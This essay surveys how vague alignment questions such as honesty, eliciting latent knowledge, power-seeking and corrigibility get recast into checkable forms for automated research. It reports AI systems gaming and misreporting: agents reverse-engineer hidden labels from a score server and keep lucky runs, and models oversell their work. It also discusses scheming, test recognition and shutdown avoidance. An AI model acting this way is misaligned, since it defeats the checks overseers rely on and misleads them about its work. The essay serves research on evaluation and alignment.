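# Recasting conceptual alignment problems into forms that AI systems can work on and people can check

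## Why checkable questions matter for automated alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users or developers want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* distinguishes alignment, which concerns a system's motives, from competence and morality. An aligned system may be too incompetent to succeed, and a system that runs a large phishing attack for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Alignment research includes training methods, tests for misbehaviour, and arguments about whether any of these will still work on systems more capable than people. AI developers now delegate parts of this research to AI systems, and how much they can delegate depends a good deal on the kind of question.

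Some alignment questions are empirical, such as whether a training method lowers a model's score on a test of deception. Anyone with the model, the test and enough computing time can find out. Others are conceptual, which here means that neither an experiment nor a proof can settle them as they stand, because their terms or their standard of success are unclear. One example is the question of what counts as honesty in a model. A model may repeat a falsehood it cannot recognise as false, choose true statements that mislead, or give an account of its reasoning that does not match the computation behind its answer. Researchers have to decide which of these are dishonest before they can learn much from an experiment on honesty, and reasonable people disagree about this.

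### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and checkers

The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as a spectrum. For example, writing the code that runs an honesty test on a new model is crisp, while deciding what the result implies about the model's honesty once it is in use is fuzzy.

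Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed. The main example Bowkis and colleagues give is the overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can state exactly what makes a photograph contain a bus, yet people judge such photographs well and can supervise a system that does the same.

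A checker is whatever is used to decide whether to accept an answer, such as a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof), a held-out test set, an experiment or a human judge. Suppose a researcher claims to have removed a model's sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence. The checker could be a set of questions in which the user states a wrong belief, with a rule for scoring whether the model sticks to the truth. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property the researcher cares about. Here that property is a general tendency to tell people unwelcome truths, but the score covers only a few hundred questions.

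Researchers who want a more capable model can usually measure its capabilities, adjust the training and measure again. But they cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to use proxies and make fuzzy judgements about what the proxies imply. Bowkis and colleagues use honesty as an example. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, but it is easier to train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. If those evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent could become excellent at predicting their outcomes without learning to design an experiment that reveals honesty.

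AI systems improve fastest where a checker exists. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, needs a way to decide which outputs earn a reward, and an automatic checker can do this millions of times. A checker also helps once the system is at work, because the system can make many attempts at low cost and the checker can pick out the best. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of one of its research agents at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. For a given failure, its reported best method is the highest-scoring of about 150. Such a search can tolerate many bad ideas because low-scoring ones can be discarded. Without scores, a person would have to read all 150 proposals and might not be able to tell the good ones from the merely plausible.

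Leike relied on this asymmetry when he told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. The asymmetry has limits. Chen and colleagues point out that their top score is partly luck, because it is the highest of 150 noisy scores. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder and larger tasks, where readers tend to have the most difficulty noticing.

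Recasting means trying to restate a vague alignment question so that people can check a proposed answer. It takes four main forms, and the question about honesty can illustrate each.

- A formal conjecture turns the question into a mathematical statement precise enough to prove or refute, for instance that a given training procedure always yields a model whose reports match its internal estimates.
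- A toy-model prediction applies a proposed account of honesty to a small, simplified system in which researchers know the true answer, and compares the two.
- A benchmark fixes a set of test cases and a scoring rule, such as questions that put a model under pressure to contradict what it states elsewhere.
- A decomposition splits the judgement into smaller ones, such as whether the model had the information and whether its answer conveyed it, in the hope that people judge the parts better than the whole.

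### From a minimal viable product to automated researchers

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research predates any system that could carry it out. In March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. People would build a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed for its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He argued for this on the belief that people can recognise a good alignment idea more easily than they can think of one. He added that if they cannot, ideas from human researchers face the same obstacle.

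In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the core technical problem. Its immediate aim was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. The team would develop a training method for tasks that people find difficult to evaluate, using AI systems to help with the evaluation. It would validate the resulting model by automated searches for problematic behaviour and internals, and test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the pipeline detected them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, summarises the plan as building a trustworthy automated researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team disbanded before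 the four years were up, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote almost all research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier, and that Claude did most of the transcript reading. But Leike's team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after spending a good part of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so methods built on reasoning could not help.

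He responded by looking for parts of alignment that can do without such progress, and he lists several in which researchers already have a score. For models in production there is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to draw misbehaviour out of another and a third judges the transcript. For most other areas, he suggests, researchers could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it became difficult to exploit. The original 2023 programme put the supervision of difficult judgements first, whereas the newer one starts with whatever researchers can score, in the hope that the results will help with the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) had also recommended this order.

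Two Anthropic studies followed the newer plan, and in both, people had made the question checkable before AI agents began work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes copies of Claude looking for better ways to train a strong model under a weak one's supervision. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score. In August, Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that had public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy.

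### Africa's bottleneck claim

David Africa, an alignment researcher, thinks this preparatory work is now the scarce part. His essay *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (14 March 2026) begins with five properties of a research task that determine how soon AI automates it: how easy the output is to verify, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Because these properties tend to go together, he sorts research into four categories.

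| Category | Africa's examples | His expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model; implementing a published method; proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear | Near-full automation of most alignment-relevant tasks within 6–12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a domain | Working out what a circuit inside a network represents; designing a new test for sycophancy; proving a new property of a debate protocol | Continued progress without an obvious wall, probably slower in theory than in machine-learning experiments |
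| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it; deciding what a safety case about scheming would have to demonstrate | Something like a twofold improvement from AI as a sparring partner, with no step change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Setting a research agenda; weighing different kinds of evidence on how far to trust a model | Probably the last to give way |

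(Deceptive alignment is, roughly, good behaviour in training from a model that has other aims. Scheming is the covert pursuit of such aims, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.)

The argument depends on category C. One of Africa's examples is the "persona" of a language model, the character it seems to adopt. Researchers could formalize it as an attractor of a dynamical system, a latent factor, or a cluster in the network's internal activations. Each choice leads to different experiments. Africa says an AI system can easily produce twenty candidate formalizations, but for the foreseeable future a person must judge which one captures the concern that prompted the question. As experiments become easier to run, the benefit of a good choice grows, as does the work wasted on a bad one. He concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and instead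 back researchers with good judgement about which directions to pursue.

He can cite benchmarks for categories A and B. For C, he relies on conversations and the research agendas he knows, three out of five of which explicitly state that the right crisp questions have not been found. His entry on quantitative evidence about formalization begins with "Thin!" and asks for good benchmarks. The bottleneck claim therefore rests on informed testimony. The lack of a benchmark is what one would expect if the claim were true, since a benchmark for formalization would need a way to check whether a formalization is the right one.

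Leike's account is somewhat at odds with Africa's. He says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. Africa could still be right, because an afternoon spent choosing a question can determine how useful months of machine time will be. But a footnote of Leike's suggests that execution still took substantial human work at the end of 2025. In an informal poll, alignment managers would have given up 10 to 25 per cent of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, is closer to Africa's view in that it disputes the assumption that productivity in alignment research will rise with model capability.

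The categories may also not be as separate as the table implies. A reader replying to Leike observed that long "crisp" tasks involve many fuzzy choices, such as what to plot or which patterns to mention. If those choices matter, delegating category A also means delegating some of category D. Leike answered that most of them arguably do not matter much.

Africa forecast that category A would be almost fully automated sometime between September 2026 and March 2027, a window that has now opened. Chen and colleagues' agents already survey the literature, write up a method, implement it, train the model and build on one another's results. These tasks cover most of category A and, in a narrow setting, some of category B. The evidence is one laboratory's report on its own models, but it fits the forecast.

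The forecasts about task length are harder to score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Africa started from a horizon of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and projected horizons for October 2026 of about a day and a quarter, two days or four days, depending on the rate of doubling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. All three projections exceed that limit, so those measurements cannot reliably show which is closest.

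Africa was tentative about mathematics, guessing that well-specified theoretical work would lag behind machine-learning experiments by six to twelve months and so need human researchers for longer. But his own figures showed rapid progress. In March 2026 the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, up from about 10% a few months before.

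The forecast on formalization itself runs until September 2027. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced human researchers, let another 30 choose their own direction, and found that the human ideas did not improve performance. This is some evidence against the view that human guidance will become more valuable across the board, but not against the forecast, because the human ideas were about methods. People had already chosen the ten failures and had decided, for example, that "deception" would mean stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. That decision is category C work. Chen and colleagues also propose that a person choose or build the benchmarks and that agents search for methods that do well on them.

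Africa also says that he is most likely to be proved wrong by new ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly derive empirical predictions from a formalization. These would move work from category C towards category B. Successful recasting does the same for one problem at a time.

Even close colleagues disagree about whether a given problem has been successfully recast in a checkable form. Leike counts scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's ceiling that a training method closes. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, as Leike does, name scalable oversight as an example of a task that remains hard to supervise, unlike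 tasks with benchmarks. Both sides know that researchers can compute PGR, but they disagree about whether a better score would mean progress on the original problem.

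## Preparing a vague question and choosing its checkable form

People who recast a problem can bring a disagreement like the one over PGR into the open before any experiment begins, by writing down what made the problem hard and what a good score would establish. Researchers have no standard procedure for this, but several groups use parts of one, and the parts fit together in this order:

1. Write down the worry and the decision that depends on it.
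2. Write the feature list, which records what makes the original question hard.
3. Draft several candidate restatements, in more than one form if possible.
4. Say for each candidate which features it keeps and which it drops.
5. Choose a form.
6. Specify the checker, and try it on answers whose quality you already know.
7. State in advance what a success would show and what it would not.

The main temptation is to start at step 6. Someone who already has a benchmark can easily come to believe that the question was always about that benchmark.

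### The worry and its feature list

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer truthfully, using questions whose answers people can check. The developer then needs to know whether the model will also be honest on questions people cannot check, such as whether a long program written by another AI system contains a deliberate weakness. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered this training plan first in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is about getting a model to report what it knows and people cannot see. They found the plan plausible at first sight because the model already needs some understanding of the situation to make its predictions, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for it to answer.

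Here, the developer is deciding whether the model's reports may replace a human review of the program. Writing this decision down establishes how good the answer has to be. A model that is usually honest is already useful if the developer only wants to know which programs to review first. But if the reports replace the review, a model that is dishonest only where people wouldn't notice is about the worst outcome, because nobody is checking the programs any more.

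A feature belongs on the list if the question would become much easier without it. For this question the list might read:

- Missing labels: nobody can supply correct answers to the questions that matter.
- Hidden knowledge: the model has information that would change people's answers if they had it too.
- A label-predicting rival: training could produce a model that predicts what people would say, and its answers match those of a truthful model wherever people are right.
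- Stronger models: the developer wants the conclusion to hold for successors that do not exist yet.
- Unclear cases: some answers mislead without being false.

The last entry can be dropped with the least loss, since the rest of the problem stays almost as hard without it. Christiano and colleagues explicitly drop it by restricting themselves to what they call the narrow version, which concerns unambiguously wrong answers to straightforward questions about the world. Dropping the label-predicting rival, however, would remove the worry altogether, because if truthfulness were the only way to fit the training answers, ordinary training would find it.

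### Drafting restatements and attacking them

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker proposes a test case where it might fail. The builder then says what model the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the case is implausible. The breaker needs a new case if that reply succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* notes that this is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, and recommends treating the game as cooperative, since both players want the same thing.

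The game works on restatements of a question as well as on training strategies. One person, the builder, proposes a checkable version of the question, and another looks for a system that would pass the check and still justify the original worry. For example, the builder might propose scoring the model's answers on a fresh set of questions that people can check. A model that predicts people's answers would pass, so the check doesn't distinguish it from a model that reports the truth. The builder then has to find questions on which the truth differs from what people believe.

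Breakers also need rules, because otherwise they can win with quibbles. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a counterexample has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. Neither side has to be fully precise from the start, but both must always be able to become more precise on request. That is a sensible rule for recasting, because formal definitions take a lot of work and most candidates fail long before they need any.

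Adding detail can also show that an objection to a candidate is wrong. In *My research methodology*, an essay on the same approach, Christiano tells a failure story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story is impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, but he then finds a more complicated story in which the difficulty remains. A drawback of the approach is that each failure story rules out some designs, so after enough far-fetched stories researchers may be left with a few designs suited only to unlikely dangers.

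### What speaks for each form

A formal conjecture suits a claim about all systems of a kind, which no number of tests can establish. Leike's newsletter post *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* calls for a theory in which one can make precise statements about any system that are either true or false. Stating a claim formally also lets a program share the checking with a person. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that most readers can't follow. If someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a proof assistant, the program checks the proof, and a person has to check only that the formal statement expresses the intended one. That remaining check is important because, according to Miranda, a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof at all.

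A toy model is usually better for studying a causal mechanism, because researchers know the true state of the system, can change one thing at a time and can see whether the proposed cause has the proposed effect. Many people doubt that researchers can learn much about large neural networks from such simple systems. Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that a technique which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning, since he knows of no technique that needs complexity to work. This argument gives more reason to trust a failure in a toy model than a success, because a method that works in a toy model may still fail in a large one. Christiano accepts this, and would start with the simple case and move on to harder ones.

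A benchmark suits behaviour that researchers can sample, such as how often a model contradicts itself under pressure. Researchers can test a real model without simplifying it or having a theory of how it works, and the benchmark gives AI agents a score to improve. However, it covers only behaviour that appears in the sample. A model can get full marks even if it behaves badly once in a million answers, or only when it has access to a real bank account.

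Decomposition suits a judgement with many parts, such as an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They still consider the split useful if people can judge each part better than the whole, but how often this is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

The question about honesty can take any of the four forms, and each loses something different.

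| Form | Restated question | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal conjecture | For every model in a defined class, does this training procedure yield answers that match the model's own estimates? | Missing labels, hidden knowledge and the label-predicting rival, as explicit assumptions; stronger models, if the class includes them | Unclear cases; any real network that does not fit the definitions |
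| Toy model | In a simulated world where the labeller cannot see some events, will a small trained model report those events? | Hidden knowledge; the rival; missing labels, because researchers withhold them from training | Stronger models; unclear cases |
| Benchmark | After training on questions that non-experts can answer, does a real model answer correctly where only experts can? | Real human mistakes; a rival that predicts non-experts; some hidden knowledge | Questions that experts cannot answer either; stronger models; cases on which experts disagree |
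| Decomposition | For one answer that nobody can check directly: does the model understand the question, is the answer wrong, and does the model know it? | The original questions; hidden knowledge; unclear cases, if judges may record them | Protection against the rival wherever the judges share the labellers' mistakes |

The benchmark version uses tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, an approach Bowkis and colleagues recommend for studying supervision in general. They also suggest using completed research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. In both the benchmark and the toy model, somebody has the missing labels and hides them from the training process. This makes scoring possible, but it also means that neither version contains a question to which nobody knows the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*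 (2023) takes a middle course between a simulated world and a full benchmark by extending the approach of Christiano and colleagues to experiments on language models.

Which loss is acceptable depends on the decision from step 1. A developer who wants to choose which programs to review first can accept the benchmark's gaps, because the reviewers will still catch some of what it misses. If the model's reports will replace the review, the developer needs answers to the questions the benchmark leaves out. A toy model could then show whether the bad outcome can occur and what causes it, and a conjecture could state the conditions that would rule it out. Neither would show whether the real model meets those conditions.

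### Specifying the checker

Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. A model that answers every question correctly agrees with 950 of the labels, while a model that predicts the labels, including the mistakes, can agree with all 1,000. Scoring by agreement would then rank the model that predicts labels above the one that answers correctly.

Finding and removing the 50 mistakes does not solve this, because both models then agree with all 950 remaining labels and get the same score. Christiano and colleagues make the same two points about training, that any labelling mistake favours the model that predicts people and that the two models do equally well without mistakes. Researchers can tell the models apart with questions that the labellers would get wrong but to which somebody else knows the true answers. On 100 such questions, the truthful model scores 100 and the label-predicting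 model scores 0. A model that predicts the experts who supplied the true answers would also score 100, which is the loss recorded in the table.

The example can also be used to test the checker. Before training anything, a researcher can fill in one answer sheet with the truth and another with the labellers' opinions, then run both through the scoring code. If the code doesn't score the true answers higher, it isn't ready to score answers whose quality is unknown. Such a trial also catches simpler faults. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models rated arguments within a fixed reply length. One model rarely reached the limit, but another usually ran out of space while still reasoning, so the researchers reran it with four times the space. Without the rerun, its score would have depended on the length of its reasoning as well as the quality of its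 judgement.

Checking also has to be fast, because AI systems now produce answers much faster than experts can read them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers, with up to three attempts at each. The median attempt cost between about $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round. The models returned a proposed proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200. The team did not try to have experts verify these. Instead, a fresh copy of the same model checked them and accepted 84 per cent. The team warns against treating these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

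AI systems can also game the checkable form of a question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiment on training a strong model under a weak one. They removed all the labels from the agents' working environment and had the agents send predictions to a separate server that returned only a score, but the score still revealed answers. For the test items they were least certain about, the agents changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out which answer was right. They also tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On mathematics questions they found that the most common answer was often correct, and on coding questions they ran the code to see whether it worked, so the weak supervisor had no part in the result.

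None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data from a different source, so testing on it did not expose them all. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each discovered method on entirely new datasets, and conclude that the bottleneck is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

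How much of a check must stay hidden depends on its form. A proof assistant can be public, because reading its code does not make a false proof valid. A benchmark's answers must stay hidden, and sometimes its purpose must too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for covert misbehaviour as scheming_test.py, a file name the model under test might see. An honesty test has the same problem, because a model that recognises the test has a reason to be honest during it.

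### Saying in advance what a success would show

The statement for the honesty benchmark might be that a high score would show, for this model and these subjects, that training on answers non-experts can check led to correct answers on questions where only experts can check. A high score would not show that the model tells the truth where experts are wrong. The statement should also cover a low score, which could mean that the model was dishonest or that it did not know the answer. The benchmark cannot distinguish these unless the researchers have separate evidence of what the model knows.

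Bowkis and colleagues give a useful template for the first half of such a statement. Anyone arguing that good performance on a training proxy implies good performance on the true task has to show that the two are correlated, that they stay correlated once the model is in use, and that the model still performs well on the proxy then. A benchmark result usually bears only on the first of these claims, and only for the cases it covers. Tests made after the recasting can still reveal that a feature of the original question was lost, and they are much easier to design if someone wrote down at the start what the score was supposed to mean.

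### What AI assistants can contribute

AI assistants can help most obviously with steps 3 and 4, by drafting candidate restatements and attacking them. Drafting is easier, but the only evidence of how much AI helps with it is Africa's impression. The evidence on attacks is better, and it depends heavily on whether the restatement is formal.

AI systems have had good results finding counterexamples to formal statements. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports a system trained to find counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work. It solved 49.8 per cent of its validation problems on the first attempt, while the best existing model in the comparison solved 25.4 per cent. Lean checks the proofs, so people don't have to trust the system that wrote them.

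Conjectures in real mathematics papers are less tidy, and Jenne and colleagues found that many of the 70 counterexamples proposed by models missed the point. One was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the automated review, about 60 per cent were objects that a specialist would routinely try. The reviewing models classified many of them as relying on an assumption that the mathematicians had left unstated, even though the solvers' instructions were to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

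This is close to what someone drafting a restatement needs, though mathematicians may find it annoying. For example, the table's conjecture about honesty covers the case where the training set contains no questions, and it fails there for a reason unrelated to honesty. If an assistant points this out, it has found a missing condition at a cost of about a dollar. A person still has to decide whether a given counterexample shows careless wording or a real flaw in the idea.

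Informal definitions are harder. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated. Five human raters with training in philosophy or linguistics judged a sample of 60 counterexamples and accepted 32 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent of the same sample, and was more lenient in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a human rater. The human raters did not agree especially well with one another either, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task.

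In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, and the later ones read like lists of exceptions. Their accuracy, as rated by Claude, stopped improving after the second round, and the share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48 per cent to 9. This suggests asking for only one or two rounds of attack when recasting a question, and having a person decide which objections deserve a repair. The study used Claude Opus 4.5 and older models, and newer ones may keep producing good objections for more rounds.

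It is less clear whether models can help with that decision. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests how well they judge critiques of philosophical positions, and finds that models with a better general reputation also do better here. In its example of a failure, a model praises a critique about the is–ought problem (the difficulty of deriving what ought to be from what is) as "focused" and "devastating". The dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques written by people. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a human reference rater marks each critique on seven qualities, including clarity, correctness and strength, and a model does well if its marks are close to the rater's. The checker therefore measures agreement with human labels. Where the rater is wrong, a model that predicts the rater's marks will score higher than one that judges the argument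 correctly, as in the example with 1,000 questions.

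## Stating an alignment problem as a formal conjecture

A proof assistant can check the answer to a formal conjecture, but people still have to judge the question. Somebody has to turn a worry in ordinary language into a mathematical statement, which usually takes five steps:

1. Choose mathematical objects to stand for the AI system and its surroundings.
2. Define the worrying property in terms of those objects.
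3. State the claim, including which systems and environments it covers.
4. Try it on trivial and extreme cases, and repair it where it fails for a reason unrelated to the worry.
5. Look for a proof or a counterexample.

Two alignment problems show the steps well: power-seeking, and corrigibility, which is a system's acceptance of correction. In both, most of the later disagreement has been about the first three steps rather than the proofs. (Other conjectures, such as the no-coincidence conjecture and matching sampling principle of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and the theorems about debate between AI systems, come from similar work.)

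### Power-seeking: from an informal thesis to a theorem

The best-known form of the worry about power-seeking is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival and resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this conflates two claims, that power would help with most goals and that agents with those goals will actually pursue it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

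In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a version they could prove. They model the agent's surroundings as a finite Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one step later is worth half as much as reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. They use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

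In a small example, an agent can go left to outcome A, where it stays forever, or right into a hallway. From the hallway it must go on to outcome B, C or D, where it also stays forever. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If γ is close to 1, nearly all the agent's reward comes from its final outcome, so the optimal policy leads to the best of the four outcomes. Each outcome has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and only A requires going left, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

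At the other extreme, where γ is close to 0, only the next state matters. The agent compares A with the hallway, and the probability is 1/2. For values in between, going right is optimal when

R(A) < (1 − γ) R(hallway) + γ max(R(B), R(C), R(D)).

A uniform draw falls below a number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the probability that right is optimal equals the average of the right-hand side. A single draw averages 1/2 and the largest of three draws averages 3/4, so the probability is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. It rises with γ, so the more the agent cares about the future, the more likely it is that keeping its options open is optimal.

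The next step is to define power. Turner and colleagues treat it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent does from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, A has a POWER of 1/2 and the hallway has a POWER of 3/4 at any discount rate.

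The action that leads to more power is not always the one that is more often optimal, although it has been in the examples so far. Turner's essay on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an environment in which going to a dead end has about a 91 per cent chance of being optimal because the distribution of rewards is skewed, even though the alternative leaves the agent a further choice. The conjecture that actions leading to more power are more often optimal therefore needed extra conditions and a definition of "most goals" that did not depend on the choice of reward distribution.

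Turner and colleagues solved this by shuffling the rewards. Suppose A is worth 10 and B, C and D are worth 1, 2 and 3. An agent that cares about the long run goes left. But there are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes, and A gets the 10 in only 6 of them, so the other 18 favour going right. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

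The words "at least as many" matter in the trivial case where every state has the same reward. Shuffling the rewards then changes nothing, so no permutation favours either action. The definition allows this, since zero is at least as many as zero. A stricter definition requiring more than half of all permutations to favour going right would have failed here for a reason unrelated to power.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Suppose each of two actions lets the agent reach its own set of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then most reward functions, in the sense just defined, make it optimal to end up in the larger set. A shutdown state is a single outcome that the agent can never leave. If the agent can reach other lasting outcomes only by staying on, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In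 Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while surviving lets the agent reach thousands of outcomes. A related result holds at every discount rate, but it requires a closer match between the two sets of possible futures.

### Why trained systems may differ

One objection to the informal thesis is that people who worry about power-seeking are projecting human drives onto machines. The theorem answers this objection by showing that the tendency to seek power follows from the structure of the environment, without any such drive. It does not settle how much this implies about real AI systems.

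Turner and colleagues wrote that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the key conclusions to generalize. By May 2023 Turner was much more negative. In a note added to the top of his essay, he calls the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and says it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

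The theorem defines the agent's goal as its reward function. In training, however, reward is a signal used to adjust a network, and the resulting network need not be trying to get reward. It may have learned habits that earned reward in training, or some other aim that coincided with reward. Shuffling the rewards would change the training process, and the theorem doesn't cover what the changed process would produce.

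A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality, noting in its abstract that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal. It shows that decision procedures tend to seek power if they are retargetable, meaning roughly that a change in their parameters can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. This result covers many more systems, including some that learn, but it is still a count over possible settings, and developers do not choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that some permutations are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

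Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose a developer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and replaces outcome A in the hallway example, the best of the 1,003 final outcomes lies in Dreamland with probability 1,000/1,003. The same reasoning that showed agents avoiding shutdown then implies that nearly all of them should enter Dreamland.

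One could accept this conclusion, but then developers have an easy safeguard and the threat is not very durable. Or one could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the thousand states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, and it seems the more sensible one. But if it is right, the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

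A defender of the theorem might answer that real-world outcomes differ in ways that goals could plausibly be about, whereas sheep are interchangeable. This is reasonable, but it relies on information about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed not to need that information. The difficulty starts in step 1, where someone had to decide what counts as a separate state.

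An agent that keeps its options open does not necessarily disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and say they do not yet formally understand when or why this would happen. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in their sense to put itself in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales.

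### Corrigibility: five requirements and a failed candidate

If some AI systems will have reasons to avoid shutdown, developers would like to know how to design one without them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) broadly describes a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it builds new systems. Ideally the agent would also understand that it might be flawed, but the researchers say they are not close to being able to formalize this. They therefore narrow the problem to a shutdown button, as a small model of it.

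In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, is the programmers' possibly mistaken attempt to specify their goals, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function, U, for the agent to maximize. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for U and test a candidate, utility indifference, which coauthor Stuart Armstrong developed.

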